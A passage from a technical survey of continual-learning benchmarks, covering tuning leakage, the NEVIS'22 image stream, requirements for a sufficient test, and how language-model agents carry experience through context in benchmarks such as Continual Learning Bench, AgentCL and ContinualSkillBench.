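- None gives a measure of similarity between tasks that is computed from the data alone. Continual World, the robot sequence that penalty methods did badly on, comes closest with its measurements of transfer between pairs of tasks, but those depend on the agent that the researchers used.
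- Split CIFAR-100 appears in the literature with anything from 2 to 50 classes per task, and often with a new random grouping for every run.
- Only two, the CLOC photographs and a set of driving scenes called CLAD-C, contain no marked boundaries of any kind.

A statement that one method beats another on split CIFAR-100 may therefore concern closely related tasks or unrelated ones, and readers cannot tell which.

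### Settings chosen on the test sequence

Researchers commonly choose a method's settings, such as penalty strength or a detector's threshold, by running the whole sequence several times and keeping the values that score best. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes this tuning over complete lifetimes as leaking information that an agent with only one life would never have.

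Short sequences make the leak worse. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each setting's score on each task varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average over five tasks then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best of the 20 averages will be about 4 points above the true value by luck. Over 79 tasks, the excess is about 1 point. In practice all settings face the same tasks, so some of the variation cancels, but luck could still easily produce a gain of one or two points on five tasks.

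Veniat and colleagues chose the settings for each task using only that task's validation data, and let the learner pass through the stream once. The exception was EWC, which they tuned on the whole stream. This favours EWC, so the table above, if anything, understates its losses.

### A hundred and six tasks

*NEVIS'22* (Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues, 2022) goes further in separating tuning from testing. Its stream has 106 image classification tasks and about 8 million images, from handwriting to satellite pictures and chest x-rays. The tasks come from public datasets used in a sample of papers from about 30 years of computer vision conferences, and they are in chronological order. Researchers may tune their methods on the first 79 tasks. The score is the average error on the last 27, which the learner goes through only once.

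Almost every method that reused earlier networks beat training a new network for each task. The best simple method, which fine-tunes the most closely related earlier network, lowered the average error by up to 5 percentage points. But this advantage stayed about the same from task to task in the second half of the stream, and none of the methods got better at learning with experience. Even on nine of the last tasks, which were closely related and mostly x-ray datasets about Covid-19, the methods did almost no better than new networks.

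Ablation experiments suggest where the transfer came from. The table shows the fine-tuning method's average error on the last 27 tasks with parts of the earlier stream removed.

| Earlier tasks available | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 0.276 |
| All except ImageNet | 78 | 0.303 |
| Only the larger datasets | 40 | 0.270 |
| A random selection | 40 | 0.282 |

Removing one large dataset did more harm than removing 39 datasets at random. The methods mostly transferred knowledge from a few large datasets and did not build it up from many small ones. This would be hard to discover with ten equal-sized tasks cut from a single dataset.

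Nine tasks appear twice in the stream, at least ten years apart, which gives a small test of recovery. On average, the fine-tuning methods learned a task faster the second time. For two datasets, choosing a related network brought the gain close to the maximum. The method that always continued from the most recent task did worse on average, and on one set of scenes it learned more slowly the second time.

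The benchmark is limited as a test of task-free learning because its baselines keep a separate network for every task, so they cannot forget, and because the learner receives each task as a complete, labelled dataset. It tests transfer between known tasks, at a scale large enough to show when a trend is absent. A single run can take several days on a machine with 16 high-end graphics processors. Bornschein and colleagues provide a short version with 24 tasks, which most methods finish within a day on the same hardware.

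### What a sufficient test needs

A benchmark that is meant to show whether a learner finds the structure its tasks share, and recovers old tasks without help, would need the following:

1. The experimenter should build the tasks from known common parts, so that the right amount of reuse is known. A matching stream of unrelated tasks serves as a control.
2. At least 20 different tasks are needed to see a trend of the size assumed above, and preferably 100 or more, because plasticity loss can start late.
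3. Old tasks should return after gaps of varying length. For each return, a new task of the same kind should follow, since a learner may do well on a returning task simply because it learns every such task quickly.
4. The learner should receive no boundary signals. The experimenter keeps the true contexts for scoring, and repeats the scoring with other cuts.
5. Some changes should be abrupt and others gradual.
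6. Each task should be hard enough that a new network is still far from its best score after a few examples.
7. Researchers should fix all settings on a separate development stream.
8. The scores should include errors along the stream, accuracy on old tasks without a reminder, and accuracy after a few examples, all from the same run.

The OSAKA scenario meets several of these conditions, but any particular task rarely recurs in its streams. The tasks in CL-Bench, a benchmark for language-model agents, are designed to share hidden structure.

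By a rough calculation, the full list requires 10,000 rounds of training. Running four methods and two reference learners on five random versions of a stream with 100 tasks that each appear twice takes 200 × 5 × 6 = 6,000 rounds. One reference learner starts afresh on every task, and the other knows the true contexts. Trying 20 settings for each method on a development stream of 50 stretches adds another 4,000 rounds. A five-task benchmark with the same learners and the same numbers of random orders and settings needs 550 rounds, so the longer test requires about 18 times as much training. If a round takes one minute, the longer test occupies one machine for a week. If a round takes an hour, as it might with a language model, the test takes almost 14 months.

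Testing adds to this, because the number of pairings between saved networks and tasks grows with the square of the number of tasks. Inamdar and colleagues' design takes 2,000 few-shot tests for 20 tasks and would take 50,000 for 100. Testing a random sample of earlier tasks at a few moments would be enough for most purposes.

Benchmarks can include longer task sequences if each task takes little compute. One run of Dohare and colleagues' bit-flipping regression problem took 15 minutes on one processor core, so they could repeat it 100 times for every setting. Small problems like this can reveal late effects and trends, but success on them may not carry over to larger models or richer data, so the more promising methods would still need a run on something like NEVIS'22. Using separate benchmarks for forgetting, transfer and detecting changes would take even less compute. But as *Continual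 Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out, good results on separate benchmarks do not show that a single learner can do all of these things in one lifetime.

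## Can language-model agents find hidden structure and revise it when it changes?

A language model can learn from its earlier work without further training if it can read a record of that work. This matters most for agents, in which a language model takes several steps, such as running database queries or editing code, and sees the result of each. Developers usually freeze the model's weights before release, so anything an agent learns while working has to reach the model as text.

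### Learning without new training

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two ways for experience to improve an agent. Developers can update the model's weights through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or they can keep the weights fixed and change the software around the model. That software controls the context, which is the text the model reads before it responds. It can carry experience forward in several forms:

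- **Full history:** the transcripts of earlier episodes stay in the context.
- **Notes:** the model writes notes, revises them as it works and reads them before each step.
- **Retrieved memories:** the software stores facts outside the context and brings back the ones that look most relevant.
- **Saved skills:** the model writes instructions or code for a kind of problem and loads them when a similar problem comes up.

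An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent that kept a memory while doing simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant. It improved over repeated trials, and its memory raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

Text can change a model's behavior faster than weight updates, because a fact affects the next answer as soon as it enters the context. New text also can't overwrite anything in the weights, and a developer can delete a wrong note. But the context has limited room. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, found that old and new experiences compete for that room, so the conflict between stability and plasticity moves from the weights to retrieval. For example, if a music app notes that a listener skips loud songs when she is tired, the note helps only if the app retrieves it at those times.

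### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether agents can discover structure they haven't been told about. It has 301 problems in six domains, and each domain is a separate stream.

| Domain | Problems | What the agent can discover | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database exploration | 40 questions | What cryptic column names mean, and which prices are in cents | A migration after question 20 |
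| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed betting rules | The opponent changes four times, and two opponents return |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | The full set of channels, including silent ones | More channels become active over three stages |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues | How each code repository is organised | A second repository replaces the first after nine issues |
| Survival estimates | 20 studies | What affects survival in a fictional disease | Five kinds of study, each with its own column names and biased sample |
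| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates for groups of products and places | The visible store rotates, and irrelevant columns change |

The designers made the structure specific to each stream, so that a model could not have learned it in pre-training. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

Only the poker opponents and the database migration directly contradict what an agent has learned. In the radio, survival and sales domains, the underlying facts stay the same and the agent sees different parts over time. The migration is awkward because some old knowledge still seems to work. For example, it adds a column with updated prices but keeps the old price column, so an old query runs without an error and returns an outdated price.

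### Measuring the gain from experience

A strong model can score well without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a reset before every problem. The gain on a problem is the reward with experience minus the reward without it. To compare domains, they divide the average gain by the most the agent could have gained:

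normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

This has the same form as the forward transfer score in Continual World, with the reset agent in place of a network trained from scratch.

In the database domain, the agent may run up to 15 queries before it answers. A correct answer after three queries earns 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and a wrong answer earns 0. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, earned 22.053 points over the 40 questions with the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, or 0.551 per question. Its total gain was 13.853, so without experience it earned 8.2 points, or 0.205 per question. The maximum is 1, so the normalised gain is

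(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.436

Experience therefore gave the agent about 44% of the improvement that was possible.

### The June results

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory, nearly all of them five times per domain. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average gain, 25.4%, compared with 18.2% for the same model with a notepad. ACE, a system that keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem, gained 8.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and cost the most. The values in the table come from applying the formula to the published totals for each domain.

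| Normalised gain | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 25% | 44% | 11% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Radio | 24% | 35% | 23% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Survival | 7% | −13% | 16% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
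| Sales | 71% | 65% | 75% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Cost of a full run | $30.40 | $38.60 | $31.50 | $18.40 | $18.30 | $62.80 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system Mem0 gained as much as full history at the same cost. The averages depend heavily on the sales domain, which has only 12 problems. Without it, Sonnet's average gain with full history falls to about 16%.

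The notepad's average gain of 18.2% depends partly on a low baseline in the survival domain, where a score of 0 means that the agent's estimates are no better than giving every group of patients the study's average. Without experience, Sonnet scored 0.58 in total in the full-history setup but −1.58 in the notepad setup. With experience, the notepad agent scored −0.78, which is still worse than using the average but counts as a 16% gain over its own baseline. Measured against the full-history baseline, it would be a 51% loss, and the notepad's average gain over all six domains would be about 7%. The notepad may have hurt the agent's work within a single study, or its low baseline may have been bad luck. Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance variation in the baselines.

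The streams are also too short to show the main drawback of full history, which is that the agent has more to read on each new problem. If every problem adds the same amount of text, the agent reads twice as much on problem 200 as on problem 100, and its total reading grows with the square of the number of problems. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) makes this objection and argues for measuring gain and cost late in a long run instead of averaging over a short one.

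### Holding on to wrong conclusions

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly reach wrong conclusions early and keep them even after feedback shows their answers are wrong. They don't report how often this happens, and neither of the two failures they trace step by step is an example of it.

In the sales domain, an agent concluded that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. It then concluded that it had underestimated the same bed and forecast growth of about 16% a year, up to 580. It was reacting too strongly to the latest feedback. In the survival domain, an agent had seen 14 studies when it met one that didn't measure the traits defining 28 of the 36 patient groups. It could have estimated these groups from the earlier studies, but it treated those studies as irrelevant and gave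 all 28 groups the same numbers. Its reward was 0.005, compared with an average maximum of 0.162.

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how often stored knowledge lowers an agent's scores. They split the memories that four systems had built on three Continual Learning Bench streams into single claims, then compared the agent's scores on later problems with and without each claim. Between 12% and 33% of the claims clearly lowered the scores. The rate was lowest for Mem0 and highest for a system that turns transcripts into skills. Some of the harmful claims had become outdated, while others relied on information that the agent would not have later or did not fit the later problems.

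Their remedy, RIKA, keeps a count for every claim. Supporting evidence from later problems raises the count and contradicting evidence lowers it, and the agent sees only the claims whose count reaches a threshold. The threshold is 1 for a claim that a tool's output confirms directly, such as the name of a column, and higher for a generalisation. RIKA had the highest overall score with each of four models, ahead of full history and the other memory systems, so the June result in favour of plain history may be due more to poor filtering than to a limit of memory systems.

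The counting rule is slow to drop outdated claims. A directly confirmed claim with ten supporting observations stays in the context until the agent has collected ten contradictions, so the claims it confirmed most often before a migration take the longest to remove. Bayesian Gradient Descent has a similar problem, since its weights change more slowly the more old data it has trained on. RIKA can avoid this delay by limiting a claim to one version of the database, but only if the agent notices that the version has changed.

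### Mixing the streams without labels

Continual Learning Bench runs its domains separately, so an agent's history contains only one kind of problem. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) shuffled the benchmark's six streams together with 97 customer-service conversations from a bank and gave the agents no labels. Their results, published in October, include newer models.

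| Average reward (maximum 1) | No history | One shared history | Separate histories chosen by a router | Router also chooses the type of memory | True domain known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 | 0.284 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 | 0.478 |
| Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 | 0.408 |

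One shared history barely helped any of the models. Most of the improvement came from keeping separate histories. The router, a language model, uses short descriptions of the existing groups of problems to assign each new problem to a group or start a new one. It plays the same role as FiUni's comparison of each new batch with its stored tasks, but it works with text. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the full system came close to the version that was given the true domain, and it cost 65% to 72% less than one shared history.

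This is strong evidence that agents need to separate unrelated experience, but weaker evidence that they can recognise a hidden context. The router can usually identify the domain from the wording, because a poker hand and a database question look nothing alike, but it can't detect from a question about prices that the database has just migrated. Philip and colleagues also chose their library of memory types while developing on Continual Learning Bench, which may have favoured them on these domains.

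The same issue arises within a single domain. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a stream of code repairs in which the saved skills stayed the same and only the rule for retrieving them changed. Depending on that rule, a skill that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the June ones, because they come from a mixed stream that includes the bank conversations. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems, with slightly different averages. It has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which appear on the company's other leaderboards.

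### Reusing what was learned on new problems

Three other benchmarks test whether earlier problems help with different, later ones.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests memory designs on coding, research and reasoning, using two kinds of problem stream. In compositional streams, later problems can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones, while naive streams don't guarantee this. The compositional streams separated good designs from bad ones, but the naive streams hardly did. On naive streams and on new problems outside the stream, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse. These results support building benchmarks from known common parts.

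*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has streams of 100 problems each in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, ordered roughly from easy to hard. After each problem, the agent gets feedback and can write or revise skills. Agents that did this earned a higher average reward than agents reset before every problem in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain, counting only problems where both versions gave a valid output.

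To find out whether the skills caused the improvement, Guan and colleagues also tested agents that kept their history and feedback but couldn't save skills. Across two models and three domains, the average reward was 0.469 with resets, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills. Skills tended to help when the answer had to match exactly, while history alone usually did better on open-ended answers. GPT-4o, the weakest model, saved more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

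Part of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the grader accepts. On healthcare questions with a short exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86% correct, with or without skills. An agent is more likely to learn an answer format that quickly than a large amount of medical knowledge.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on household tasks in a simulator. An agent first practises two basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, and then attempts an unseen task that combines similar actions, such as tidying a room. Across eight combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate on the harder tasks was 8% without practice, 35% with the practice transcripts in the context, and 30% with a written skill summary. Practising more than one basic task did not consistently improve success further.

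The benchmark makes this transfer fairly easy. The experimenters choose relevant practice tasks, so the agent never has to search its memory. It also picks each action from a list. Every basic action takes three steps, such as walking to an object, looking at it and picking it up. One practice task may therefore teach most of the procedure, which would explain why more practice added little.

### A faster start but a similar finish

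Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested agents that do machine learning research. Each agent got 30 minutes per problem to build and test models, for example to forecast traffic or find an equation that fits some data. The problems came in streams of three to five related ones. One version of the agent kept its conversation and files from earlier problems in the stream, and the other started afresh each time. The table shows how many points out of 100 the version with experience was ahead.

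| Agent | First solution | Speed of finding good solutions | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The speed score averages the quality of the agent's best solution so far over the 30 minutes, counting quality as zero until the agent has a working solution. Experience improved this score for all five agents, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions. On average, agents with experience led by 24 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 points at the end.

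The largest speed gains come mostly from starting sooner. With experience, Kimi K3 reached its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier. Its final solutions scored about 73 without experience, so having one of that quality for an extra 9.2 of 30 minutes is worth about 22 points, roughly the whole gain. When Qin and colleagues removed the advantage of an earlier and better first solution, no agent still did better with experience. Experience evidently helped the agents reach a good first solution sooner, but didn't make them better at improving it.

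They also replaced the continuous session with written lessons from the same stream or an unrelated one. Relevant lessons gave three of the four agents better first solutions but slowed their search, and final results hardly changed or got slightly worse. In some runs, specific lessons kept an agent on a weaker type of model. These findings are tentative because the lesson experiment covered one stream and most of the study's comparisons use a single pair of runs.

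### Retention, adaptation and transfer in these benchmarks

| Benchmark | Retention | Fast adaptation | Forward transfer | Hidden boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Indirectly, when poker opponents return | Yes, every problem counts | Yes, when conditions change | In some domains |
| AgentCL | Partly, through a second pass over the stream | Not separately | Yes | No, problems are separate |
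| ContinualSkillBench | No | Not separately | Yes | No |
| EmbodiedCLBench | No | Partly, learning from one or two examples | Yes | No, practice and test are separate phases |
| Continual AutoResearch | No | Yes, speed within each problem | Yes | No, but some patterns stop holding |

In all five benchmarks, the agent knows when one problem ends and the next begins. Continual Learning Bench is the only one that tests unannounced changes in the rules at any length, and it does so only in some domains. The agent gets no notice that the database has migrated or that it faces a new poker opponent, but its prompts do name the code repository and the medical study.

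Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into a stability part, measured on the first problem after each change, and a plasticity part, measured on the rest. Their stability part is closer to forward transfer than to retention, because it measures how well old experience helps under new conditions. It also depends on very few problems. In the database domain, it depends only on question 21, because the agent has no experience at question 1.

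None of the five benchmarks tests whether an agent can still answer an old question under the old rules after the rules have changed. Such a test would be useful even with the full history in context, because the agent would have to work out which old transcripts apply. The poker matches against returning opponents come closest. However, the best system achieved only 7% of the possible gain at poker, so most agents had learned too little about their opponents for the return matches to test their memory.
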